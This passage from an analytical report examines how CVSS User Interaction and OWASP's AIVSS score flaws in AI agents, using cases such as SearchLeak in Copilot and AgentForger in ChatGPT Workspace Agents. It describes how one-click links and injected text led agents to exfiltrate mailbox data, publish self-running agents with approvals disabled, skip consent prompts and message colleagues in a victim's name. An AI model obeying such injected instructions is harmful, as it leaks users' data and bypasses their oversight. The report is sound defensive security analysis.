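2. The employee clicks it, and Copilot's search page opens.
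3. Copilot treats the attacker's text as the employee's own request and searches the mailbox.
4. What Copilot finds reaches the attacker while the reply is still appearing on the screen.

According to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*, the employee typed nothing, entered no password and did not click a second time. The link went to a real Microsoft address, so checking the domain would have reassured the employee. A very careful employee could have noticed that the link was unusually long, and Varonis advises users to be suspicious of such links to Microsoft 365. After the click, the employee could see Copilot working for a moment and perhaps an odd reply, but by then the data had already been taken.

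The demonstration extracted the title of one email. Varonis infers a wider danger because Copilot can access whatever the employee can open: messages, calendar entries, and documents in SharePoint and OneDrive. Email titles alone can be valuable, since some contain security codes for other accounts. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers before Varonis published, and The Next Web reports that the company found no evidence of misuse.

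Microsoft rated SearchLeak Critical on its own severity scale but gave it a CVSS Base score of 6.5 (Medium). It scored the flaw as requiring user interaction and causing a High loss of confidentiality, with no loss of integrity or availability. Adjusting for the fix and the lack of known exploit code lowered the score to 5.7. A security team would therefore rank SearchLeak much lower if it sorted flaws by CVSS score than if it sorted them by Microsoft's label.

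NVD entered UI None, which raises the Base score to 7.5 (High). NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 06/18/2026* (2026) lists the reason as "User Interaction not identified" and contradicts The Next Web's report that NVD agreed with Microsoft on 6.5. NVD probably entered None because it did not know the attack needed a click, not because it had decided that a click no longer matters once Copilot does the rest. Microsoft's one-sentence description did not mention a link, and NVD had already entered None by 11 June, four days before Varonis explained the attack, according to NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 06/11/2026* (2026). The 18 June comparison covers 40 Microsoft flaws. NVD changed Required to None for six of them and gave the same reason each time.

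Microsoft's value is correct because the attack fails unless someone other than the attacker clicks. NVD's value also results in the same score, 7.5, for EchoLeak and SearchLeak, even though only SearchLeak requires the victim to open anything.

### OpenClaw: three flaws and three kinds of click

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on its user's computer. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) reported in February that over 100,000 developers had entrusted it with permissions such as access to their WhatsApp, iMessage and Slack accounts and unrestricted control of their computers. An attacker who takes over the assistant gains these permissions without breaking into each account.

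Oasis Security found another way to hijack OpenClaw agents. By the usual definition it is a one-click attack, because the victim has to visit a malicious website, although VPN Central's *OpenClaw 0-Click Vulnerability Lets Malicious Sites Hijack AI Agents* describes it as needing no user action. The "zero-click" label fits better if it means that the victim neither sees nor approves anything after the page loads. In June 2026 a third flaw appeared in the public databases with much lower scores.

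| Flaw | What the person does | What follows | CVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-25253 (depthfirst) | Makes one click | The attacker runs programs on the computer and can steal data and keys | 8.8 in version 3.1, assuming UI Required and High losses throughout |
| Oasis Security's flaw (VPN Central) | Visits a malicious website | The attacker silently takes over the agent | 8.8 on the same assumptions |
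| CVE-2026-53841, June 2026 | Opens an exported record of a session, then follows a link in it | The attacker's script runs in the browser | 6.1 in version 3, 2.1 in version 4.0 |

The scores for the June flaw come from *CVE-2026-53841* (2026), an entry in the database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. According to the description, a trusted operator must open the file and then click the link, which rules out a UI score of None. The operator has some reason to trust the file because it comes from their own assistant, but they get two chances to stop. The description doesn't mention the agent doing anything after the second click.

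The June flaw is an ordinary web flaw in an agent's software. The user has to act twice, the damage is modest, and the reasons for scoring a flaw lower when it needs a click apply much as they did before agents existed. A click in a product with an agent becomes more dangerous when it gives the attacker control of what the agent can already reach, not simply because the agent is there.

### AgentForger: a link that created an agent

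ChatGPT Workspace Agents let employees build agents that work with their email, calendar, files and chat. An employee normally chooses a template, writes instructions, connects accounts, reviews the sharing settings, tests the agent and publishes it. In July 2026, Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* disclosed AgentForger, a flaw that let an attacker replace nearly all these steps with one click on a link.

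The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* reports that the attack required the employee to be signed in to ChatGPT, have access to Workspace Agents and have connected at least one account, such as Outlook or Slack. In the demonstration, the link arrived in an email offering a time-saving template and led to a genuine ChatGPT address. No consent screen appeared after the click because the employee had already connected the accounts.

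ChatGPT then built an agent, gave it access to the connected accounts, published it and started it. It set the agent's permissions for reading, writing and deleting to "Never ask". The agent checked for the attacker's orders every five minutes, and the employee never had to open ChatGPT again. The product had confirmation prompts, but the attacker could use instructions to turn them off, so the first click also removed the need for later ones.

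In Zenity's tests, the forged agent searched the connected accounts and found a merger document, employees' pay and a database password. It also messaged colleagues in the employee's name, and one test involved a request to approve a $242,500 transfer. Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June, and OpenAI fixed it within four days by removing the link feature the attack depended on. Zenity calls the flaw critical but gives no CVSS score, so there is no published UI value to compare with SearchLeak's.

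### Permission given once

A user approves access once when connecting an account, and the software relies on that approval from then on. Coding tools can similarly ask programmers whether to trust a folder's contents when they first open it. Asking only once is reasonable, because an assistant that requested access to the mailbox before every search would be close to useless. But it also means that an attacker can use the access later, when the user is no longer thinking about it.

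In AgentForger, the employee may have connected Outlook months before the attack, for a good reason and with nothing suspicious on the screen. No new consent screen appeared when the attacker's link arrived, so even the habit of reading consent screens carefully would not have helped.

A vendor could argue that once a user has connected an account or accepted a folder, the agent's later use of it falls outside the vendor's threat model, the set of attacks the product is supposed to resist. This is partly right, because a program has to rely on a user's permission and can't protect people from everything they knowingly allow. If accepting a folder means agreeing to run the code inside it, accepting one that contains harmful code may be a bad decision by the user rather than a flaw in the tool.

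The argument is weak for connected accounts. The employee agreed to let ChatGPT use Outlook on their behalf, but not to let anyone who could send them a link use it too. The Decoder reports that Zenity attributed the flaw to the platform's assumption that the user had personally created, approved, scheduled and launched the agent. OpenAI accepted the report within a day and changed the product, so it evidently did not think the earlier permission settled the matter. Microsoft likewise treated SearchLeak as a vulnerability, even though the employee's organisation had deliberately given Copilot access to its mail and files.

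Accepted folders are a harder case because the attacker may have written the files that the user agreed to trust. The protection then depends largely on the information in the trust prompt and on whether the files have changed since. A programmer who accepts a harmless project on Monday has not reviewed instructions added on Thursday. Plugin4Shell had the same weakness, because the code changed after the review. If permission is tied to a folder's name, it still applies after the files change, but tying it to the exact contents would mean renewing it after every change.

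### The chance of a click and the cost of one

The risk from a one-click attack is the chance that the person clicks multiplied by the loss if they do. User Interaction concerns the chance of a click, while an agent's standing access to mail, files and accounts increases the loss.

Suppose one employee in twenty opens a malicious link. If the click exposes a single account, and each compromised account counts as a loss of 1 unit, the expected loss is 0.05 units per employee. If the click instead gives the attacker an agent that can reach twenty such accounts, the expected loss is 1 unit, the same as from a zero-click attack that is certain to compromise the single account. Requiring a click still prevents 95% of the loss that a zero-click version of the agent attack would cause.

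The public assessments of the two Copilot attacks fit the view that requiring a click still makes an attack less likely. CISA marked EchoLeak as automatable. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-42824* reports that CISA marked SearchLeak as not automatable, and lists an EPSS estimate of 0.5% for SearchLeak, compared with 7.2% for EchoLeak. The EPSS figures deserve little weight because the sensors behind them would probably miss either attack. CISA's judgement is more useful, and it fits the fact that a SearchLeak attacker must wait for each person to click.

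None of these accounts includes a measured click rate, but there are reasons to expect the attacks to succeed more often than ordinary phishing. The links in SearchLeak and AgentForger led to addresses that employees use every day. The attacks also needed no second step after the click. If 5% of recipients open a phishing link and 30% of those enter a password, the attacker succeeds with 1.5% of recipients. An attack that needs only the click succeeds with all 5%, more than three times as many. Both attacks are scored as "User Interaction Required" in CVSS 3.1, because the metric covers whether a person must act, not how many times. A larger reward also justifies more effort on each victim, such as researching a finance director for a week before writing one convincing message.

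Requiring a click still protects some short-lived data, because the attacker can't control when the user clicks. A security code in a mailbox may expire within minutes, so a SearchLeak click the next day would come too late to get a working code, although a confidential plan would still be there. In AgentForger, this protection ended with the employee's first click, after which the attacker could give orders at any time.

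A click also does less to limit an attack's spread if a compromised agent can message the victim's colleagues. Zenity's forged agent sent internal phishing messages that led to further compromised agents. Each new victim still had to click, so the attack was not strictly a worm. But if one colleague in twenty clicks, an agent that messages a hundred colleagues produces five new compromised agents on average. At that click rate, the attack can keep growing if each agent messages more than twenty colleagues, until it runs out of new people to reach. The actual click rate may be higher, because the colleagues know the sender.

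### Whether the impact metrics already cover it

Defenders of CVSS can reasonably reply that the standard scores the difficulty of an attack separately from its damage, and that an agent with broad access increases the damage. On this view, the analyst should record the wider access under confidentiality, integrity and availability and leave the User Interaction metric unchanged, because changing both would count the same fact twice.

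SearchLeak is a fair test because Microsoft published every value and the flaw's reach depends almost entirely on what Copilot can search. The table uses the version 3.1 formulas. It keeps UI at Required and confidentiality at High, and changes only how the rest of the damage is assessed.

| Assessment of the damage | Base score | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's: nothing spreads beyond the vulnerable component, no loss of integrity | 6.5 | Medium |
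| As Microsoft's, but the damage spreads | 7.4 | High |
| The damage spreads, with a Low loss of integrity, as Microsoft judged for EchoLeak | 8.2 | High |
| Nothing spreads, but the loss of integrity is High | 8.1 | High |

The reply is right that the impact metrics can change the score a lot. Applying Microsoft's EchoLeak assessment to SearchLeak would add 1.7 points, considerably more than the click subtracts. The two attacks exploited the same assistant and threatened much the same data, yet Microsoft judged that the damage spread only in EchoLeak's case. There may be a technical reason, since the flaws were in different parts of Copilot, but none has been published.

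The Confidentiality metric in CVSS 3.1 cannot reflect the wider access. Its highest value, High, applies to a total loss of confidentiality, but also to the theft of a single item, such as an administrator's password, if the consequences are serious enough. A version of SearchLeak that exposed one password-reset email could therefore get the same 6.5 as the real one, which exposed the mailbox, the calendar and the company's shared documents. An organisation that declares confidentiality especially important can raise its own score for SearchLeak to 8.3, but that setting is based on how much the organisation values secrecy and doesn't account for how much its assistant can search.

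The reply is stronger for AgentForger, where the agent could change things as well as read them. If the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component, and the loss is High for confidentiality and integrity but None for availability, the score is 9.3 (Critical) even with UI Required. Removing the click would raise it only to 10.0. However, the score would be the same if the forged agent ran once and stopped, because CVSS 3.1 has no metric for how long an attacker keeps access.

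The reply is right that the extra damage from each click belongs under impact, but the impact metrics record only part of it. Changing SearchLeak's User Interaction value to None would bring its score closer to the danger, but the value would be false because someone does have to click.

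## How to score user interaction when an agent takes the step

SearchLeak needs a person to click a link, so its User Interaction (UI) value is easy to choose. The choice is harder when an agent opens the attacker's email or web page. CVSS has no value for an agent, so the analyst has to decide whether the agent counts as a user or as part of the software. The analyst must also decide whether to count the person who gave the agent its task, or the person who approved its action. These choices lead to four possible readings of the metric.

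| Reading | What the analyst assumes | UI value |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-in | The agent takes the user's place, so its steps count as the user's | Passive or Active, as if a person had taken the step |
| System | The agent is part of the vulnerable system | None |
| Request | The person who gave the agent its task took part unknowingly | Passive |
| Approval | The person who accepted a confirmation prompt took part knowingly | Active |

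In the earlier full-impact example, None scores 9.3, Passive 8.7 and Active 8.6, so whether the analyst may enter None matters more than the choice between Passive and Active.

### What the text of version 4.0 supports

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) refers to both a "human user" and a "user-initiated process". The argument for treating an agent as a stand-in for the user relies on the second phrase. An agent that someone started fits it, and the attacker has to wait for the agent to read the message.

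The definitions of the individual values do not fit the reading that treats an agent as a stand-in for the user. The value None applies when no human user other than the attacker interacts, while Passive and Active both require an act by "the targeted user". A program that opens an email by itself therefore meets only the definition of None. *User Interaction*, a page from CERT/CC, the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, compares the current definitions with older ones. The older definition of None excluded interaction from "any user", which left some room to treat a program as a user, but the current one excludes only interaction from "any human user". FIRST's definition of a local attack also describes user interaction as done by "another person".

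A "user-initiated process" is probably a program that a person starts and that then encounters the attacker's content. In one of FIRST's examples of Passive interaction, a person runs an application that calls a malicious program the attacker has planted. The person never interacts directly with the planted program. A user who asks an agent to summarise an altered web page is in much the same position, so the example supports the request reading.

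FIRST counts interaction as Passive in an example where the person deals only with the application. This counts against the objection that EchoLeak doesn't qualify because its victim dealt only with Copilot, and Passive interaction must involve both the vulnerable system and the attacker's payload.

Counting a user's request as interaction needs a limit, because somebody once started almost every program. FIRST's example of None is an attacker who sends packets to a target system, even though somebody must have started that system. A workable test is whether a person has to do something after the attacker's content is in place. FIRST doesn't state this test, but it fits all of FIRST's examples. Under it, an attack by hostile email is Passive if the email arrived before the person started the agent, and None if it arrived afterwards and the agent reads it unprompted.

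FIRST's guidance on where a vulnerable system ends supports treating the agent as part of that system. FIRST defines a system as computing logic with "a coherent function and set of security policies", and treats a product as one system if it serves one purpose for the customer. A smart speaker and a database that only the speaker uses count as one system. By the same reasoning, Copilot's language model and its mailbox search are one system, and when Copilot opens an email, the system is processing its input.

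This reasoning works less well for AutoJack, where the flaw was in AutoGen Studio's local service and a separate agent opened the page. Even there, the agent's step alone cannot justify Passive or Active, because both require a human user and the agent is not one, wherever the analyst draws the system's boundary. But if somebody must ask a question or approve a command, None is still wrong, even when the analyst treats the agent as part of the system.

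The approval reading has the clearest support, since FIRST lists accepting a prompt as an example of Active interaction. But the attack must need the approval, and a person must give it. A flaw in MoviePilot, an open-source program with an agent that browses the web, met neither condition, because the attacker's text could lead the agent to run a dangerous command and supply the required confirmation itself. GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a list of flaws in how software builds prompts for language models, shows that the security company VulnCheck scored this flaw as Passive.

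### Four hard cases

The table applies each reading separately to four cases. The last column combines the readings that the text supports, and its test is whether a person must act after the attacker's content is in place.

| Case | Stand-in | System | Request | Approval | Value the text best supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scheduled agent reads the mailbox overnight | Passive | None | None | None | None |
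| A user asks for a summary of a page that an attacker has altered | Passive | None | Passive | None | Passive |
| A user approves a command that the attacker's text led the agent to propose | Active | None | Passive | Active | Active |
| The agent runs the same command under auto-approval | Active | None | Passive | None | Passive if a person starts the task after the text is in place, otherwise None |

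The overnight agent is the easiest case to score, because its owner set the schedule before the attacker sent anything and is asleep when the agent reads the message. A flaw in OpenHuman, an assistant that people connect to their Gmail, Slack or Notion accounts, worked this way. According to vuln.today's *CWE-1427*, background agents checked the connected accounts every 20 minutes by default, and an attacker's message could make them send email or disclose data without showing the user an approval dialog. The flaw's published user interaction value is None.

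An agent may be switched off or may ignore the hostile text, so someone who treats the agent as a stand-in for the user could object that scoring User Interaction as None overstates the attacker's control. In CVSS 4.0, that uncertainty fits better under Attack Requirements, because no person took part. This metric covers conditions the attacker does not fully control, including those that may force the attacker to try several times. For a full-impact remote flaw that needs no user interaction, recording such a condition lowers the score from 9.3 to 9.2.

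The request for a summary is harder to score. The text supports Passive, but the person asking has almost no chance to notice anything, and the agent lacks a person's reluctance to open a strange message. Of the four premises behind the lower score, only the one about control clearly still holds, because the attacker must wait for the request. Passive is a legitimate value here, since it has always covered people who cannot recognise an attack. But the score then falls by 0.6 almost entirely because the attacker has to wait, and the wait may be short if people use the agent all day.

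Microsoft did not count the user's question as user interaction when it scored EchoLeak. Its severity scale for AI systems likewise rates a prompt injection as Critical if it can take another user's data without user interaction, and gives "zero click" as the example. This is a sensible way to rank danger, since the user who asks the question does not protect against the attack, but it follows the security industry's use of "zero-click" more closely than FIRST's definition of Passive.

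The last two cases involve the same flaw and the same command, but a different setting changes the user interaction score. FIRST has two rules for flaws whose severity depends on a setting.

### The configuration that the Base score assumes

The first rule is that an analyst setting the published Base score must assume that the system has any configuration the attack requires. A vendor therefore cannot lower the score by pointing out that few customers use that configuration.

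Suppose an attack makes an agent run forty commands in a row, and no user would approve all forty. The attack needs auto-approval, so the analyst assumes that auto-approval is on. User Interaction is then Passive if a person must start the task and None otherwise. It cannot be Active, even if the product asks for confirmation by default.

The rule is less decisive for a single command that a user might well approve, because that attack can succeed with either prompts or auto-approval on. FIRST gives a similar example in which a component normally requires high privileges, but one organisation's set-up grants them without checking who the user is. FIRST leaves the published value at High and lets that organisation change its own copy to None. By analogy, a vendor whose agent asks for confirmation by default could publish Active, and a customer who uses auto-approval could correct the value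 in its own copy.

An analyst could also reasonably assume auto-approval whenever the product offers it, because FIRST wants the Base score to reflect the reasonable worst case across deployments. Two careful analysts could therefore score the same full-impact flaw differently, one at 8.6 and the other at 9.3. The example about privileges is more specific guidance, so Active is defensible here if the vendor explains which setting it assumed. Manifold Security avoided the problem with Claude for Chrome by rating each setting separately.

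### Modified User Interaction

The second rule concerns Modified User Interaction (MUI), an organisation's replacement for the published UI value. FIRST designed the modified metrics mainly to record extra defences, which usually lower the score, but it explicitly allows changes that raise the score.

An organisation that runs an agent unattended under auto-approval can change User Interaction from Active to None. In the full-impact example, this raises the score from 8.6 to 9.3 in version 4.0, or from 8.8 to 9.8 in version 3.1. If an employee still starts each task, that request counts as Passive interaction under a strict reading of the text, so removing the approval prompt raises the version 4.0 score only from 8.6 to 8.7.

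MUI is at least as useful for old flaws in ordinary software. The WebKit flaw in CISA's catalogue requires a victim to load a page, so the published value is correct when a person uses the browser. If a company's agent opened web pages overnight in a browser with the same flaw, no person would have to load anything, and the company could set MUI to None, raising the score from 8.8 to 9.8. The browser's vendor cannot make this change for all customers because it does not know which of them let agents use the browser.

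Changing UI may not be enough for flaws that depend on a file. Two flaws in Eclipse Theia, a programming editor, could pass an attacker's instructions to the editor's AI assistant when a developer worked in a hostile project. The Eclipse Foundation scored each as a local attack with Active interaction, which gives 8.4. If a company's agent fetches and opens such projects with no one present, changing only UI to None raises the score to 8.6. But FIRST's definition of a local attack requires either an attacker with access to the machine or another person who performs the step for the attacker. Neither applies here, so the company has a reasonable case for also changing the Attack Vector to Network, which would give 9.3.

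FIRST also provides labels that distinguish adjusted scores from published ones. CVSS-B scores use only Base metrics, while CVSS-BE scores also use Environmental metrics such as MUI. A security team that changes 8.8 to 9.8 should label the result CVSS-BE so that colleagues don't mistake it for an error in copying the vendor's score.

The two rules handle auto-approval well enough that CVSS does not need a new metric for it, but they depend on the organisation knowing which agents run without prompts. Auto-approval may also cover only some commands or be on for only some employees. MUI takes one value per assessment, so the security team must either score each group separately or score them all as the least protected group.

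Neither rule specifies whether a user's request counts as interaction, and the answer can change a full-impact score by 0.6. FIRST could settle this by adding a sentence and an example to its guidance. MUI records only whether a person must act, not how far the agent can go afterwards, which separate schemes such as AIVSS are meant to measure.

### A score that moved by a tenth of a point

Readers often can't tell from a published score which reading the scorer used, or whether the scorer knew enough to use any of them. Microsoft fixed the flaw CVE-2026-42893 on 12 May 2026. Its one-sentence description concerns command injection in M365 Copilot, but Microsoft lists the affected product as Outlook for iOS. vuln.today's *Outlook for iOS CVE-2026-42893* (2026) records that the score rose from 7.4 to 7.5 on 26 October 2026.

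The UI value on display did change, from Required to None. So did the value for whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component, which version 3.1 calls Scope. The two changes almost cancelled out:

| | Damage spreads | Damage stays within the component |
|---|---|---|
| UI: Required | 7.4 (Microsoft) | 6.5 |
| UI: None | 8.6 | 7.5 (NVD) |

Changing UI alone would have raised the score by 1.2 points, but changing Scope then lowered it by 1.1. The two scores therefore differ by only 0.1 points, so comparing them alone would not reveal the disagreement about both metrics.

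The disagreement predates October. Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-42893 Microsoft Outlook for iOS Tampering Vulnerability* (2026) rates user interaction as Required. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 05/22/2026* (2026) already rates it as None, because NVD had not identified any user interaction. NVD may have decided earlier, since OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-42893* (2026) shows that NVD had analysed the flaw by 13 May. Most likely, the tracker, or the data it relies on, switched from Microsoft's assessment to NVD's. There is no sign that anyone had reconsidered how to score a step taken by an agent.

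The switch also changed the tracker's automated explanation of the flaw. In vuln.today's July version, the victim had to interact with the attacker's content. In the October version, the attacker needed no action from the victim, with the caveat that this could not be confirmed because no source explained how the attack begins. Microsoft presumably knows how it begins, so its value deserves more weight than NVD's. Nobody outside the company can apply any of the four readings without that information.

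### Why scorers disagree

NVD treats other Microsoft flaws the same way. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Microsoft Corporation as of 06/09/2026* (2026) compares Microsoft's values with NVD's for 40 flaws. Microsoft entered Required for 15 of them. NVD changed eight of those to None, including SearchLeak, each time for the same reason. It never changed None to Required. These figures overstate how often the two disagree overall, because every flaw on the list has at least one disputed metric.

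NVD does not always favour None, as its disagreement with Wordfence showed. Its choice seems to depend on whether it finds a user action, such as browsing, in the public information. NVD is therefore more likely to choose None when a vendor publishes only a one-line description, regardless of what the attack requires.

Better descriptions would not remove all the disagreement. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* cites a survey of 196 professional CVSS users by Wunder and colleagues, in which people rated the same flaws differently from one another and from their own earlier ratings. The main cause was ambiguous definitions, such as that of Scope, the other metric on which Microsoft and NVD differed. Experienced scorers therefore struggle with unclear definitions even when they don't have to decide whether an agent is a user.

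### The flaws under CWE-1427

CWE-1427, an entry in MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration, covers software that builds prompts from outside data in a way that leaves the language model unable to tell that data from the developer's instructions. GCVE listed 19 such flaws in October 2026, all with a user interaction (UI) value. Where a flaw has scores in both versions of CVSS, the table uses the version 4.0 value.

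| UI value | Flaws |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Passive | 2 |
| Active | 4 |
| Required (version 3.1 only) | 3 |

Of the 19 flaws, ten are scored None for user interaction and nine are scored as requiring it. The sample is so small that even if it were random, the true share scored None could be anywhere from about 30% to 75%. It isn't random, because vendors choose how to classify their own flaws. Microsoft, for instance, put CVE-2026-42893 under a general category for command injection.

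Several of the ten None values also have little to do with an agent taking a user's step. In one case, the attacker talks directly to a company's chatbot, so there is no victim to click. In another, a calculation service runs any code it finds in a mathematical expression. CISA scored four more, all for Salesforce products, based on descriptions that do not explain how an attack starts. The remaining four are too few to show a settled practice.

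vuln.today adds five flaws from late October and early November. One has None, three need some interaction, and the entry for the fifth does not give a value. One of the three, in an installer from Johnson Controls, seems to be in the wrong category, since its description does not mention a language model.

The individual decisions are more informative than the totals.

| Flaw | How the agent comes to act | UI value | Score |
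|---|---|---|---|
| nnU-Net, May 2026 | An automated workflow starts whenever an outsider files an issue | None | 7.2 (version 3.1) |
| OpenHuman, November 2026 | Background agents check connected accounts | None | 8.7 (version 3.1) |
| MoviePilot, October 2026 | The agent reads hostile web content during an administrator's session | Passive | 8.7 (version 4.0) |
| GitLab, October 2026 | Another user triggers an AI feature that contains the attacker's text | Required | 7.3 (version 3.1) |

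These four scorers rated user interaction as None when software started the agent and as some form of interaction when a person did, which fits a combination of the system and request readings. vuln.today explicitly applies the request reading to a flaw in Vibe-Trading, a financial trading agent, and counts it as needing interaction because "someone must ask the agent to handle the malicious content". But it notes that Vibe-Trading accepts requests without a login, so an attacker who can reach the service could make the request themselves, and no other human would have to take part.

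A second OpenHuman flaw shows that the score can depend on something the user did long before the attack. A hostile external tool server could feed instructions to the agent. The flaw was scored Required, which vuln.today attributes to the victim having to connect the server first. The victims of the background flaw had also connected their accounts beforehand, but that flaw was scored None. The difference makes sense if the server was already hostile when the user connected it. If an attacker took over a trusted server later, the attack would need no further action from the user, and None would fit better.

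Amazon's scores for two flaws in one product are harder to reconcile. Strands Agents Tools is a package that lets agents run commands and programs after a prompt asks a person for consent. In August 2026, Amazon disclosed two flaws, 22 days apart, that could let an attacker's text make the agent skip the prompt. According to GCVE, Amazon rated User Interaction as Active for the first flaw and None for the second. All the other version 4.0 Base metrics are identical, yet the first flaw scores 7.5 (High) and the second 9.2 (Critical).

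Active is hard to justify if it refers to the consent prompt, because the attack worked by avoiding that prompt. If a user had to give the agent a task first, Passive would fit both flaws. If not, None would fit both. Either way, the descriptions give no reason to score user interaction differently for the two. Amazon's CVSS 3.1 scores reverse the order, with 8.8 for the first flaw and 8.1 for the second, because Amazon also rated the second attack as more complex. A customer who repaired the higher-scoring flaw first would therefore start with a different flaw depending on the CVSS version.

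## Severity measures that take an agent's autonomy into account

Several proposals grade severity by the agent's autonomy, the scale of the attack or the worst action the agent takes, not just by whether a person has to act.

The first doubts about CVSS concerned language models themselves. In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) used three language models, with a human check, to rate 56 attacks on language models under CVSS and three other methods. The ratings barely varied from one attack to the next. This is weak evidence against CVSS, because in a trial on nine ordinary software flaws the models exactly matched the existing CVSS assessment only seven times. The ratings may also have been similar because the attacks were. A later review, *LLM in the Middle* (2025), likewise found that many threats to systems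 built on language models got the same severity level.

### How AIVSS scores an agent

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, is developing the Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Its premise is that the same flaw does more damage in an agent than in a passive tool. In OWASP's example, a flaw that lets an attacker query a database is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but an agent with that flaw could read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

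An assessor first scores the flaw with CVSS 4.0, then scores the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors and adds up the ten scores. The table shows what 0 and 1 mean for each factor in version 0.8, and 0.5 covers cases in between.

| Factor | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human approves every action | The agent acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Broad tools with high authority |
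| Language | Structured inputs only | Natural-language prompts directly drive actions |
| Context | The agent ignores its surroundings | Broad signals from its surroundings drive decisions |
| Non-determinism | The same input gives the same result | Results vary widely, with weak limits |
| Opacity | Complete logs | Nobody can trace why the agent acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Memory lasts across sessions |
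| Identity | One fixed account | The agent can take on other roles |
| Multi-agent | The agent works alone | Complex coordination with other agents |
| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | The agent can change its tools or write and run code |

Autonomy, the factor most closely related to whether a user must click, makes up a tenth of the total score. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for financial firms, gives autonomy more prominence by grading it on its own scale, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions).

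### When averaging lowers the score

Version 0.5 of AIVSS took the average of the CVSS score and the factor sum:

AIVSS = (CVSS base + factor sum) ÷ 2 × threat multiplier × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 0.97 when researchers have demonstrated an attack but nobody has seen criminals use it. The mitigation factor is 1 when the assessor gives no credit for defences.

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, used this version to assess the Agent Payments Protocol, Google's system for letting shopping agents pay on a user's behalf. The user authorises payments through a signed mandate. In one of the 48 threats they catalogued, an attacker gets an agent to use a valid mandate more than once. They gave this threat a CVSS base score of 8.9 (High).

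With a single shopping agent, the ten factors add up to 4.0, and the AIVSS score is (8.9 + 4.0) ÷ 2 × 0.97, or 6.3. If several agents share the work, they can all reuse the mandate at once, so the multi-agent factor rises from 0 to 1. This raises the sum to 5.0 and the score to 6.7, but the severity stays Medium.

Aviv and colleagues explain that averaging keeps the result between 0 and 10 and weights the flaw and the agent equally. It also ranks the two set-ups correctly, scoring several agents higher than one. A defender of the formula could add that a score of 6.3 on one scale may not mean the same as 6.3 on another.

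But AIVSS uses the same severity bands as CVSS, so the average moves this threat from High to Medium, and a security team that sets repair deadlines by band would allow more time to fix it. The mandate flaw would need the maximum score on all ten factors for its rounded AIVSS score to exceed 8.9. With 0 on every factor, it would score 4.3. The average therefore lowers the flaw's score for every missing agent feature. A measure of added risk should not do that, because the damage described by the base score is possible with or without those features.

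### What version 0.8 changed

OWASP replaced the formula in version 0.8, which the project's chair announced on 19 March 2026 in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026). The CVSS score is now the starting point, and the agent's factors fill part of the distance between it and 10:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS base) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS base + uplift) × mitigation factor

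Aviv and colleagues used version 0.5, although they studied an April 2026 release of the payment protocol. Applying the new formula to their figures raises the mandate threat's score by about three points.

| | One agent | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| Factor sum | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| AIVSS version 0.5 | 6.3 (Medium) | 6.7 (Medium) |
| AIVSS version 0.8 | 9.3 (Critical) | 9.4 (Critical) |

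The comparison is approximate, because version 0.8 also replaced one factor, goal-driven planning, with the reliance on natural language.

The new AIVSS formula gives less weight to a required human step as the agent becomes more capable. A full-impact remote flaw scores 9.3 in CVSS 4.0 without user interaction and 8.6 with Active interaction. The corresponding AIVSS scores are 9.7 and 9.4 for an agent with a factor sum of 6, and 9.9 and 9.8 for one with a sum of 9. This is consistent with the argument that requiring a click offers less protection when the click exposes more. However, the formula shrinks every other difference between flaws by the same proportion, including differences in how much damage they do.

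In OWASP's ten worked examples, CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four bands from Low to Critical, while AIVSS scores range from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven Critical and three High. OWASP advises treating scores within a band as equivalent, so a team following that advice would treat the seven Critical problems as equally severe.

The lowest of the ten scores also contains a mistake about user interaction. In that example, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant by talking to it. OWASP sets User Interaction to Active because "the attacker must engage in a dialogue", but CVSS counts only people other than the attacker. Changing the value to None raises the base score from 2.1 to 6.3. The technical flaw then contributes 6.3 of the total 8.6 points and the agent 2.3, although OWASP presents this example as one where the agent causes most of the risk. If a victim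 also had to consult the assistant, Passive would be arguable and the base score would be 2.3.

Turning off a confirmation prompt raises the Autonomy factor from 0 to 1, which adds at most a tenth of the gap between the flaw's score and 10. For a flaw that scores 9.3, that is at most 0.07 points. But the prompt can also affect the User Interaction metric, which is Active if the attack needs the user's approval. An assessor might also count the prompt as a partial mitigation, which multiplies the total by 0.83.

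If the other nine factors add up to 5, the full-impact flaw scores 7.7 with all three reductions and 9.7 if the agent runs unattended without prompts. The prompt therefore lowers the score by two points, nearly three times as much as in CVSS. OWASP tells assessors to assume no mitigation unless they can demonstrate one that works, yet its definition of a partial mitigation includes defences that nobody has validated against realistic attacks. An untested prompt could therefore lower the score by the full two points.

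Version 0.8 is more useful for choosing a fix. When the uplift is larger than the base score, OWASP recommends restricting the agent's autonomy, tools or memory, or adding human oversight, because patching the flaw would leave most of the risk.

### Automatable and the scale of an attack

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the severity score with a decision tree. An analyst answers a few questions about a flaw, and the answers determine how urgently to deal with it. CISA backs the method and publishes its own answers for many flaws.

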